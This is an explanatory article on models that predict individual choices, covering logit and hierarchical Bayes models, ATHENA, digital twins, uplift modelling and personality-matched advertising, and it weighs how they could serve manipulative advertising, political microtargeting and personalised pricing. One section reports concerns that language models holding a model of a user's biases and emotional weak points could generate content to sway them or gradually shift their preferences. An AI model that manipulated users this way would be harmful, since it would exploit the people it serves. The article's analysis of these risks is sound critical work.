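# Misuse of Models That Predict Individual Choices: Targeted Advertising, Political Persuasion and Discriminatory Pricing

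## What these models are and what misuse is feared

An individual-level choice model is a statistical model that estimates how likely an identifiable person is to choose each available option, such as the train or the car, one insurance policy or another, or a vaccine or none. Transport planners, economists and marketers have used models of choice since the 1970s, mostly to forecast what large numbers of people will do. Bigger stores of personal data, and language models that can process text about a person, now let researchers forecast a single person's choices. A clinic can use such a forecast to pick the reminder that gets a patient to take a medicine, and a seller can use it to find the highest price a customer will accept. Several of the researchers who build these models have therefore published warnings that the models could be misused for manipulative advertising, political messages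 tailored to each voter, and prices based on data about the buyer.

Average demand is easier to forecast than one person's choices. A railway planning next year's timetable needs to know that about half the travellers on a route will take the train, but not which half. Hrnjic and Tomczak (2019), in *Machine learning and behavioral economics for personalized choice architecture*, explain why such averages are a poor guide to any one person's behaviour. They write about nudges, the small hints, reminders and warnings that steer people while leaving them free to choose. A nudge can work on average without anyone knowing whether it works on a given individual, and a different nudge may produce the same average by changing the behaviour of different people. Hrnjic and Tomczak want a model that predicts how one person, in that person's circumstances, would respond to a particular nudge.

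### The random utility model

Most choice models start from the idea of utility, a score for how much a person values an option. The random utility model splits the score for option j into two parts:

U_j = V_j + ε_j

V_j is the systematic part, which the modeller computes from recorded data such as the fare, the journey time or the traveller's age. The random part, ε_j, covers everything the modeller cannot see, such as a heavy bag, a bad mood or the offer of a lift. The person picks the option with the highest total. Because the modeller sees only V_j, the model can give only the probability that the person will pick each option.

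Getting from there to a formula takes an assumption about the random part. The usual one is that each ε_j is an independent draw from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The choice probabilities then take the logit form, which the economist Daniel McFadden made standard in the 1970s:

P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k)

The sum is over all available options. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two options, each has a 50% chance of being chosen if their scores are equal. If one scores a point higher, the split is about 73% to 27%.

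Suppose Anna and Ben can each take a train that costs 20 francs and takes 90 minutes, or a car that costs 35 francs and takes 60. Each option's score for either of them is V = −(weight on cost × francs) − (weight on time × minutes). Anna cares more about money and Ben more about time. For Anna, the train scores −(0.10 × 20) − (0.02 × 90) = −3.8 and the car scores −4.7, so her probability of taking the train is exp(−3.8) / (exp(−3.8) + exp(−4.7)), or 71%.

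| | Weight per franc | Weight per minute | V (train) | V (car) | P(train) | P(train) if the fare rises to 25 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.10 | 0.02 | −3.8 | −4.7 | 71% | 60% |
| Ben | 0.04 | 0.05 | −5.3 | −4.4 | 29% | 25% |

The average of the two is 50%, which describes neither of them. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost also gives each person's willingness to pay for a faster trip. To save half an hour, Anna would pay 6 francs and Ben 37.50. Someone with these numbers can see that a fare rise will drive Anna away sooner than Ben, and can guess that an advertisement about speed won't persuade her.

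The logit formula implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu, but people's choices often violate this. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) gives the example of the compromise effect, the common preference for a middle option such as the middle-priced wine. Extended versions of the model let each item on the menu raise or lower the scores of the others. Whoever sets the menu could misuse such a model to steer a choice without changing any price or message.

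### The data behind the weights

Nobody observes Anna's weights directly. The modeller estimates them by finding the values that make her recorded choices, or the choices of people like her, most probable. The records come from several places:

- Surveys. Tomlinson and Benson use one in which San Francisco residents reported how they could get to work and how they did, with 5,029 observations over six kinds of transport.
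- Purchases. Their insurance data hold 97,009 observations of customers who viewed several policies and then bought one.
- Browsing. A third dataset covers about 90,000 online shopping sessions, with the product categories each visitor clicked on and the one they bought from.
- Location. A home address was enough to separate city commuters from suburban ones in the San Francisco survey, and a phone can supply a much finer trail.
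- Text. Emails, meeting transcripts and chat histories contain reasons and constraints that no column of numbers holds.

How far to trust a model depends partly on whether it was built from survey answers or purchases. A stated preference is an answer to a hypothetical question about which option someone would take. A revealed preference is a choice somebody actually made, with their own money or time. Surveys can vary prices at will and can ask about products that do not exist. Swissmetro, a standard test dataset in travel research, contains Swiss travellers' answers about a high-speed underground line that was never built. But survey respondents lose nothing by answering wrongly. Buyers do bear the consequences of their choices, but purchase records cover only the options sellers offered at the prices they charged. If fares rise only at rush hour, it is hard to tell whether passengers like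 trains or need to be at work by nine. Shops and platforms have records of their own customers' choices, which academic modellers often lack.

An "individual" model may describe a group of people. Tomlinson and Benson note that a dataset often records only one choice per person, which makes it impossible to learn that person's preferences accurately. They therefore fit their models to sub-populations, such as homeowners and everyone else, and keep the word "individual" for convenience. In many published models, Anna's weights would be those of people of her age and income.

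A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and asked to answer or choose as that person would. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that covers any regularly updated model of a specific person's beliefs, preferences, judgement or vulnerability to persuasion. The paper distinguishes these models from ordinary recommender systems, which usually predict clicks or purchases in one domain and are not presented as describing the person's mind more broadly. It also describes a weaker version, the proxy model, in which a system lacks data on a patient called Diego and substitutes "patients like Diego". The paper argues that a proxy model deserves the same scrutiny once an institution treats its output as a fact about Diego himself.

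Keeping one's own data private is only a partial defence. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), an older thesis posted online that year, points out that a firm can build a predictive model from one group of people and apply it to someone outside the group. The firm still needs a few facts about that person, but not their history of choices.

### The ATHENA warning and others like it

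Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn of all three misuses in *Personalized Decision Modeling*, a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper introduces ATHENA, a method in which a language model searches for a utility formula for each demographic group and then writes a short decision rule for each person. In an appendix on societal impact, they write that someone could deploy ATHENA for "manipulative advertising, political micro-targeting, or discriminatory dynamic pricing", because it can model individual decisions in fine detail. As mitigations, they name restricted licensing, which forbids certain uses, and mandatory human oversight "for high-impact deployments". They do not specify there what counts as high-impact, who would grant the licences or who would do the overseeing.

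The paper's examples illustrate the worry. The written rule for one traveller, a man over 65 with a high income, describes him as "willing to pay up to 20% premium" for comfort. The rule for a 55-year-old man with doubts about vaccine safety predicts that he may stay unvaccinated "unless convinced by trusted figures". Zhao and colleagues also draw advice for health campaigns from the group formulas, suggesting that stressing how long protection lasts will move better-off adults aged 18 to 38 towards a booster. Both health departments and sellers could act on that advice.

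These examples are only suggestive. A language model wrote the rules, and the experiments tested whether ATHENA could predict choices. They did not test whether the traveller would pay 20% extra or whether any message changed a mind. The travel data come from the Swissmetro survey and include fares, but for hypothetical trips. Neither that survey nor the vaccine survey contains advertisements or campaign messages, so of the three feared uses, the published experiments come closest to pricing.

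The checklist that NeurIPS requires with the paper gives a less worrying picture of misuse than the warning in the paper's own appendix. One item covers safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse, and the answer is that the paper "poses no such risks". Under another item, the team also promises to release the full implementation. The checklist's examples of high risk are pretrained language models and scraped datasets, so the team may have judged that a study of train trips and vaccines falls outside that class. Public code can also carry a restrictive licence.

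Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, built a phone game in which a software travel agent shows the player one of seven guest reviews of a hotel, and the player accepts or declines the hotel. Some agents are honest and some always show the most flattering review. Using 87,000 decisions from 245 players, the team trained models to predict how people respond to sales tactics absent from the training data, which is roughly what a marketer with a new campaign would want to know. They warn that the technology could push consumers into "inefficient trades" for a seller's profit and could help manipulate public opinion. They propose ethical codes for researchers, company guidelines and government regulation.

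Hrnjic and Tomczak describe how a predictive model could be used to choose nudges for individuals. For each person, the model estimates how likely each available option is to succeed, including no nudge at all, and the option with the highest predicted chance is applied. They propose this for health care and public policy, but list unethical influence through individualised nudges as a possible large harm. The procedure works the same way regardless of whose goal counts as success. It requires records of which nudges worked on whom, which a dataset of choices alone lacks.

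Two papers from 2026 extend the concern to language models that build models of their users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personalisation but concedes that a system with a model of someone's biases and emotional weak points could generate the content most likely to sway them. It also warns of "preference laundering", in which long use gradually shifts what people want towards what is commercially or politically valuable. Bonagiri and colleagues worry about "shadow twins", models of a person built without consent, which could be used to personalise prices, gauge that person's receptiveness to political messages or rehearse persuading them.

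Tomlinson and Benson are less alarmed. They study which extra options to put on a menu so that a group agrees, disagrees or comes to favour a chosen item, and they acknowledge that a malicious actor might want to do the same. They offer two reassurances. The first is that finding the best such menu is, in general, NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their own results weaken this reassurance, because on the insurance data their approximate method made the less popular of two policies the favourite in all 252 pairs where that was possible, although only in the fitted model and not with real customers. The second seems stronger. They argue that anyone who both holds the choice data and controls the menu, such as a large retailer or a government, already has great power over the people choosing, and that a published algorithm adds little to it. The same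 could be said of ATHENA. A published method may still make such manipulation easier for organisations that have the data but lack the modelling skill.

### Message, argument or price

Targeted advertising, political persuasion and discriminatory pricing can all use the same estimates. They differ in what the model's user controls, and therefore in what the person whose choices are predicted could lose.

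In advertising, the advertiser changes the wording, image or timing of a message from person to person, while the product and its price stay the same for everyone. When people object, it is because the message worked by exploiting a weakness or by hidden means. The loss is a purchase the buyer would not otherwise have made.

A political campaign controls which arguments and, above all, which issues each voter sees. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* describes a party that presents itself to each individual as a one-issue party, a practice it calls "rhetorical redlining". If a model predicts that Alice dislikes immigrants, the party shows her its promise about immigration and shows her neighbour something else. The politician can do this without lying. It also harms people other than Alice, because no voter sees all the promises and rivals cannot answer promises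 they never saw.

A seller who uses a model to set prices may not need to persuade anyone. The buyer can understand the offer perfectly, judge it freely and still pay more than the next customer. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note in *Personalised Pricing* that an online seller can technically use the information it holds about consumers to quote each one a different price for the same product. The ATHENA phrase "discriminatory dynamic pricing" blurs two practices. Dynamic pricing changes a price over time with demand, stock or competitors' prices, and needs no data about the individual buyer. Personalised pricing, which an individual-level model makes possible, bases the price on who is buying. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges different buyers different prices for the same thing, and the term does not by itself mean that the seller broke the law.

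Most recorded cases of these practices involve commercial systems whose internals are not public. Outsiders can see an advertisement or a price but seldom the model or data behind it, so they often cannot tell whether a firm used an estimate for one person, a coarse customer segment or a simple rule. The ATHENA appendix is a statement by the method's own developers about what somebody could do with it, not evidence that anybody has. The lack of a recorded case does not show that nobody has, since a company that adapted published code for its pricing would have little reason to announce it.

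## How well models predict one person's choices

Developers usually report how well a model predicts individual decisions as a single accuracy figure, such as 80%, but that figure means little on its own. If 75% of travellers take the train, anyone can be right 75% of the time by answering "train" for everybody. The figure may also be inflated because the model's data already included the answers it was tested on. And people don't always make the same choice when given the same options again, so even a model that described someone's tastes perfectly would make some errors.

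### Learning from one shopper's purchases

Suppose a shop has records of five purchases by Anna and a million by other people. Five purchases are too few to show how much weight she puts on price, brand and package size. But treating her as the average customer throws away what those five do reveal. Hierarchical Bayes, which marketing researchers took up in the 1990s, uses both sources. It assumes that each person's weights are a draw from a distribution that covers the whole population:

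β_i ~ N(μ, Σ)

β_i is the list of person i's weights, μ is the population average, and Σ describes how much people differ. Bayes' rule then updates the estimate for person i with that person's own choices:

p(β_i | choices of i) ∝ p(β_i) × Π P(choice t | β_i)

The product has one term for each of the person's recorded choices, and each term can be a logit probability like those in the previous section. Customers with few purchases get weights close to the average, and their own behaviour counts for more as they buy more.

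In the train and car example, suppose half of all travellers have Anna's weights and half have Ben's, so that a stranger called Clara has a 50% chance of taking the train. She takes it once. Anna had a 71% chance of making that choice and Ben had a 29% chance, so there is now a 71% chance that Clara has Anna's weights. The chance that she takes the train next time rises to 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.29, or 59%. After five train trips in a row, it is 99% likely that she has Anna's weights, and her chance of taking the train next time is 71%. In this model, more trips cannot raise this above 71%, because that is Anna's own chance of taking the train.

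In 1996, Peter Rossi, Robert McCulloch and Greg Allenby applied the method to supermarket purchases to estimate the value of purchase histories to a company that sends out coupons. They calculated that the company would gain about two and a half times as much revenue by using even a short history to tailor coupons to each household as by sending everyone the same coupon. The figure came from their fitted model rather than a trial with real coupons, but the idea of using an individual choice model to make individual offers is thirty years old.

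### How ATHENA works

In hierarchical Bayes, the researcher decides in advance what the utility formula looks like. ATHENA, the method whose developers warned of manipulative advertising and discriminatory pricing, gives that job to a language model. Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They sort people into groups by gender, age and income.
2. For each group, a language model receives a list of variables, a list of permitted mathematical operations and some notes based on expert knowledge. It proposes several utility formulas.
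3. A program fits the constants in each formula and scores it by −Σ log P(choice), where P(choice) is the probability the formula gives to what a person actually chose. Lower is better.
4. The best and worst formulas go back to the language model, which suggests why the good ones work and writes new ones by altering or merging them. The loop ends when the best score stops improving.
5. For each person, the language model turns the group's formula and the person's profile into a short written rule. It then compares the rule's prediction with the person's actual choice, criticises the rule and rewrites it.

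The finished rule goes into a prompt along with the profile and the options, and the language model returns a probability for each option.

Zhao and colleagues tested ATHENA on 500 travellers from the Swissmetro survey, with two trips each, and 300 respondents to an international vaccine survey, with one record each. Both tasks had three possible answers. The table shows the share of correct predictions for ATHENA, each of its two stages alone, and some of its competitors.

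| Method | Swiss trips | Vaccine survey |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 61.0% | 41.5% |
| Logistic regression | 56.2% | 65.0% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| TabNet (neural network for tables) | 63.8% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, shown five examples | 75.8% | 56.7% |
| ATHENA, group formulas only | 65.7% | 60.7% |
| ATHENA, personal rules only | 60.4% | 54.3% |
| ATHENA, both stages, GPT-4o-mini | 81.3% | 73.5% |

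ATHENA beats its strongest competitor by 5.5 points on the trips and 7 on the vaccine survey. Its measured lead over classical choice models is much larger, partly because the baselines are poor. On the vaccine survey, the multinomial logit has an accuracy of 41.5% and an F1 score, averaged over the three answers, of 0.196, which is exactly what a model would get by giving every respondent the same answer. Logistic regression, which is mathematically similar, reached 65% accuracy on the same survey. The comparison also omits hierarchical Bayes, the obvious classical alternative for predicting individuals' choices.

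### What one record per person can teach

Adding the personal rules to the group formulas accounts for most of ATHENA's improvement on the Swiss trips, almost 16 points over the formulas alone. This gain is also the hardest part of the test to interpret, because the rewriting step compares each prediction with the person's actual choice. If ATHENA is then tested on that same choice, the rewriting step has already used the answer. The appendix gives an 80:20 split between training and test data for the utility models and the machine-learning models, but none for the personal rules.

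With two trips per traveller, the team could have rewritten each rule using one trip and tested it on the other. The vaccine survey has only one record per person, so the team either rewrote each person's rule using the same answer it then tested the rule on, or used none of that person's choices and derived the "personal" rule entirely from the profile. The profile is detailed and includes trust in government and in science, and how safe the respondent thinks the vaccine is. Predicting vaccination from those answers is useful, but a seller or a campaign seldom has them.

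When Zhao and colleagues dropped the group formulas and kept only the personal rules, accuracy on the vaccine survey fell to 54.3%, the same as GPT-4o-mini with no tuning. This is evidence against a simple leak, because accuracy should have been far higher if the rewriting had simply passed on the answers. Rerunning the study and testing each rule on choices that weren't used to write it would settle whether the answers leaked.

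All of these results come from single runs without error bars, because repeated calls to the language models cost too much. On a random subset of 100 people, ATHENA with GPT-4o-mini scored 76% and 65%. The margin of error for a sample that small is eight or nine points, so the drop may be due to chance.

ATHENA is better at predicting which option a person will choose than at estimating the probability of each option. Its average −log P(choice) on the Swiss trips was 1.09, where lower is better. Giving each of the three options a probability of one third scores 1.10, and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, scored 0.70. Zhao and colleagues attribute ATHENA's score to its cautious predictions, which they think may suit the uncertainty of human decisions. But a railway needs good probabilities to estimate how much less likely Anna is to travel if her fare rises by five francs, and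 ATHENA did not produce them on this test.

### Models trained on receipts and on experiments

Purchase records avoid some of the problems of surveys. In *Large Behavior Model*, Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), who work for the AI company Amity, used receipts from 1,500 customers of a retailer. They trained a small language model on about 160,000 transactions written out as text, and tested it on later baskets from the same customers that were withheld from training. The system writes a "Shopping-DNA" profile of each customer from the training purchases only, covering traits such as price sensitivity, favourite categories and fondness for promotions. When making a prediction, it also looks up three similar products.

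The test questions asked whether a customer would buy a given item, pass over a tempting alternative, add a certain product to a half-full basket, or respond to a promotion. The best version averaged 88.7%, against 80.1% for GPT-5.5, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI that newer ones have since replaced. This result is stronger than ATHENA's in one respect, because the test baskets are real purchases that were not in the training data.

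How much it reveals about a person is less clear. In a harder version of the test, accuracy was near chance when the prompt had no evidence of the customer's past purchases, about 60% when it listed similar items the customer had bought, and 95.9% when a single line spelled out the similarity. The model seems to rely mainly on whether the customer has bought similar items before. That is useful to a shop, but it is closer to knowing Anna's habits than to knowing how she weighs price against quality.

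Two weaker results matter more for misuse. In a trial with 662 customers, the add-on modules that adapt the model to customers improved prediction of purchases by 15.2 points but of responses to promotions by only 2.7. The model also distinguished a customer's real shopping trip from a decoy 68.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for chance. Modecrua and colleagues suggest the second result arose because the modules describe customer segments, such as people at the same stage of life, rather than individuals. They also tried a separate module for each customer, which could do better for people with 80 to 300 recorded examples but did not carry over to customers with short histories.

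Centaur was trained on far more data, all from psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gathered 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. In a typical task, the participant picks repeatedly between two slot machines, or chooses between three points for certain and an 80% chance of four. To build Centaur, the team wrote the experiments out as text and trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, to predict each participant's next response. They set aside the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

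Centaur predicted these new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. Its average log-likelihood corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice a person actually made, against 57% for the specialised models. It also did better when the team changed the story around a task or added a third slot machine.

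But Centaur predicts a participant's choices only from what that participant has already done in the same experiment. Binz and colleagues note that their data largely lack information about individual differences, such as age, personality and income. Some of their other tests concern whole populations. When Centaur played a learning task by itself, for instance, it produced the same mix of strategies as human players. A model can reproduce such a mix perfectly without being able to predict which strategy a particular person will use.

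### Digital twins put to the test

A digital twin is a model of one person based on what they have said about themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built more than 1,000 of them in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke to each participant for two hours, and the participants then completed surveys and experiments. They repeated the surveys and experiments two weeks later, which showed how often people repeat their own answers. According to *InterviewSim* (2026), a later paper on simulating people from interviews, the twins reproduced attitudes more accurately than models given only demographic facts.

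The best-known result from this work is a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks and their twins match 68%, the relative accuracy is 85%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Their study used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions on personality, money, politics and thinking skills. The team invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing a news article to applying for a job, and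 put the same questions to each person's digital twin, which was GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If Anna answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

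| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than a language model given no information about the person, and no more accurate, within the margin of error, than one given only demographics. The answers improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.2 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Using other language models made little difference, and the highest correlation in any set-up was 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, though the team thinks this may be because Centaur is based on an older Llama model.

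Better language models may not be enough to fix this. Peng and colleagues gave the same personal data to XGBoost and trained it on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. A good part of the problem therefore lies in the data, because even 500 well-chosen questions leave out much of what decides a person's next answer.

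*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) is the closest test for personalised pricing. It used the part of Twin-2K-500 that shows people a product with a price, such as a box of Capri Sun juice pouches for $9.43, and asks whether they would buy it. When people answered the same question again in a later wave of the survey, 85% of their answers matched. A digital twin given a person's full survey history predicted 56% to 57% of the answers correctly. The researchers then used a language model to search for the traits that matter for these choices, and it selected reluctance to spend and a taste for unusual brands. A twin given only the evidence on these two traits predicted 62% to 63% correctly.

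They also trained a simple decision tree on the two traits and on features of the products. It reached 68.5%. When they shuffled the traits, so that the tree got someone else's in place of Anna's, it still reached 65.2%. Knowing who was buying therefore added only about three points, and nearly all of the tree's accuracy came from the product and its price. The test had only 30 people and 20 products, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a related experiment with 100 respondents also found a small gain. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each person's survey history into background, way of deciding, and preferences, which raised overall accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points, mostly on the pricing questions.

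### Right on average, wrong about Anna

A model's average accuracy can look good because most people do the same thing. If nine in ten visitors to a website leave without buying, a model that always predicts "no sale" is right 90% of the time but never identifies a buyer. A correlation can also overstate how well a model predicts individual choices, depending on how researchers calculate it. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each participant, while Peng and colleagues did so across participants for each question. Nearly everyone likes clean water more than higher taxes, so a digital twin that predicts this for everyone will match the pattern of both Anna's and Ben's answers across those questions without using any information about either of them.

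Correlation can also rise while accuracy barely changes. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people from the same demographic group who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics predict 3 for both, so each prediction is one point off. Twins built from full histories might predict 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order. In the actual results for this question, personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy from 0.892 to 0.907.

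This difference determines what a weak model can be used for. An advertiser or campaign with a limited budget only has to rank people. If the correlation is 0.2 and scores are bell-shaped, the tenth of the population that the model ranks highest would be about a third of a standard deviation more receptive than average. That could be worth paying for across a million people, but the prediction is close to useless for any one of them, because it explains only about 4% of the variance in the answers. Setting an individual price is more demanding, since the seller needs to know roughly how much Anna would pay, not just that she would pay more than Ben.

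The models also predict some people less accurately than others. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than real people's, which means the models tend to miss people with unusual views. Hierarchical Bayes also pulls estimates for people with short records towards the average, but it does so by design, and the effect weakens as data arrive. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A firm that relied on the twins would misjudge poorer customers more often, even if its average accuracy looked acceptable.

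### From the laboratory to shops and elections

In an experiment, people see two or three options, read the instructions and answer at once. Customers of the retailer in the Large Behavior Model study choose from 38,516 products and overlook most of them. Unlike the people who said yes or no to the Capri Sun, they also spend real money.

Language models bring a further problem. Their training data includes psychology textbooks, so they may succeed on a famous experiment by reproducing its published results. Peng and colleagues found that their twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The twins also failed to show the compromise effect, and they tended to behave more rationally and show more factual knowledge than the people they represented. They would therefore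 underpredict the lapses in judgement that a seller might hope to exploit.

A model trained on real purchases does not always predict well on a new shopping platform. Modecrua and colleagues tested theirs on the online retailer Lazada, where it had to rank customers by how likely they were to redeem a voucher. Without any training on Lazada data, it ranked a redeemer above a non-redeemer 77% of the time, better than GPT-5.5. On data from Shopee, another shopping platform, it scored 65%, against 82.5% for GPT-5.5. According to the team, the model does well when words can describe the relevant behaviour and poorly when the signal is in a platform's internal codes, which the platform itself can read.

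These tests resemble elections even less, since none of them compared a prediction with a vote that someone had cast. Because ballots are secret, a campaign can't learn from Anna's past votes the way a shop can learn from her past purchases. People also vote rarely, and the candidates and issues change each time. The digital twins' correlations were lower on political questions than on others, and lower when one answer was more socially acceptable than another.

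Published results are a poor guide to what large companies can do, and could understate or overstate it. A big retailer or platform may have far richer records than these research teams had, and it can run experiments on its own customers. But high accuracy on past records does not show how the same customers would respond once the model starts setting prices and selecting messages.

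## From prediction to influence: when targeted advertising manipulates

A model that predicts purchases finds people who are likely to buy. An advertiser gains only from people who buy because they saw the advertisement, and these are often different people. Marketers call the change that an advertisement makes to one person's probability of buying its uplift:

uplift = P(buy | ad) − P(buy | no ad)

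Suppose a shoe shop is deciding whether to advertise to Anna or to Ben. Anna is a regular customer, and the advertisement would raise her chance of buying this month from 80% to 81%, and Ben's from 20% to 30%. A model that predicts purchases ranks Anna first, although Ben's uplift is ten times hers. If the advertisement costs 0.50 francs to show and a sale earns 20 francs, the shop loses an average of 0.30 francs on each customer like Anna and gains an average of 1.50 francs on each one like Ben.

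The shop may not see this in its own records. If it advertises to 1,000 customers like Anna, 810 buy and the campaign looks successful, but 800 would have bought anyway. If it advertises to 1,000 customers like Ben, only 300 buy, but 100 of them would not have bought without the ad.

Uplift can also be negative. In one large field experiment, a company recommended money-saving plans to some of its customers to try to keep them. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers it contacted left, compared with 6% of those it had not contacted. The message may have prompted people who were paying out of habit to look for alternatives.

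### Learning uplift from randomised trials

Nobody can observe Ben's uplift directly, because he cannot both see the advertisement and not see it. But the shop can estimate it by showing the advertisement to a random half of a large group of customers like Ben and comparing what the two halves buy. Ordinary sales records are a poor substitute, because advertisers choose whom to reach. If the shop advertises to people who left shoes in their online basket, those people will buy more than everyone else even if the advertisement does nothing.

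An uplift model uses the results of such a trial to estimate the advertisement's effect separately for different kinds of customer. One method uses a random forest whose trees split customers where the advertisement's effect differs most, instead of where their purchases differ most. The estimate for Ben is still an average over people who resemble him.

Trials of this kind have to be large. If 2% of visitors buy without an advertisement and 2.2% buy with it, a shop needs roughly 80,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and more to find out which visitors the advertisement influenced. Few organizations other than big platforms and retailers have that much traffic.

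Companies often try to keep customers by predicting who is about to leave and sending those people an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, argued that this can be ineffective and that companies should instead target the customers an offer is most likely to sway. She ran two field experiments, described in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza modelled who responded, then used the trial data to compare the two ways of choosing targets. Targeting the customers most likely to respond reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting those most likely to leave. In some instances,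 targeting the customers most likely to leave drove more of them away.

Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement*, tried to choose whom to target without first running a trial on those people. They worked with a German online fashion shop, which showed about half of nearly 500,000 visitors the banner "Secure your discount" and the other half "Don't lose your discount". The discount was the same, and on average the wording made no difference to sales.

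Bauer and colleagues suspected that the "Don't lose" banner would work on people who are loss-averse, meaning that they mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. To measure loss aversion, they gave 582 visitors a 15% voucher and let them keep it or gamble it for a better or worse one. They trained a model to predict a visitor's choice from data that any website receives, such as browser, device, referring site and time of the week. The banner raised revenue by about 4% among visitors whom the model classed as loss-averse and lowered it by about 3% among the rest. The team estimates that showing the banner only to the first group would have raised the shop's revenue by 1.6%.

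That estimate is less certain than its reported range of 1.4% to 1.8% suggests, because the range describes the average of 100 simulations on random halves of the data. The whole gain comes from the loss-averse group, and the effect in that group falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is stronger. The team also trained a conventional uplift model on half of the trial, about 250,000 visits, and it produced no significant gain. The shortcut can choose its targets without a trial, but the team still needed one to test whether it worked.

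### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known commercial experiments, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. So the team used a database of millions of users' likes and personality test scores to find likes typical of introverts, such as "Stargate", and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh".

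Researchers wrote some advertisements for introverts and some for extraverts on behalf of a British beauty retailer, and showed both kinds to each group. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women whose advertisement matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, though no more likely to click. Matching was associated with only about 53 extra purchases per million women reached, but the difference still mattered to the retailer, which earned a return of about 410% on its spending on matched advertisements and 219% to 300% on mismatched ones.

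Two smaller campaigns gave weaker results. Matched advertisements for a crossword app produced 1.31 times as many installations per person reached, but the gain came almost entirely from people who score low on openness to new experience. A puzzle game with an introverted audience had a slightly higher installation rate with the slogan "Phew! Hard day?" (0.37%) than with its usual "Ready? FIRE!" (0.32%).

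None of the campaigns had a group that saw no advertisement, so they could be used only to compare one advertisement with another, not to measure the uplift of advertising. Even that comparison is open to doubt, because Facebook did not show the advertisements at random. In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that its delivery system might have shown each version to different kinds of people within the same audience. If the women who saw the matched version were already keener on make-up, they would have bought more whatever the advertisement said. Braun and Schwartz (2024) make the same criticism of the testing tools that platforms offer to advertisers.

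In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the problem at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which employs four of the five researchers. Whenever Meta can show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction that considers both the advertiser's bid and a prediction of how that user will respond. An A/B test randomly divides users between two advertisements, but the auction then determines which users in each group see their group's advertisement. Across 181,890 such tests, 22% of the differences between the two audiences exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful imbalance.

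Meta's Lift tests avoid this by assigning some users to a control group. The auction runs as usual for these users, but if the advertisement wins, Meta shows them the runner-up instead. In 3,204 of these tests, only 0.16% of the differences passed the same threshold. A Lift test therefore measures uplift for the audience that Meta's system chose. Burtch and colleagues defend A/B tests as a guide to what an advertiser will get in practice, and a seller may not care whether a gain comes from the wording or from the audience, but the distinction matters a great deal for the claim that matching changed anyone's mind.

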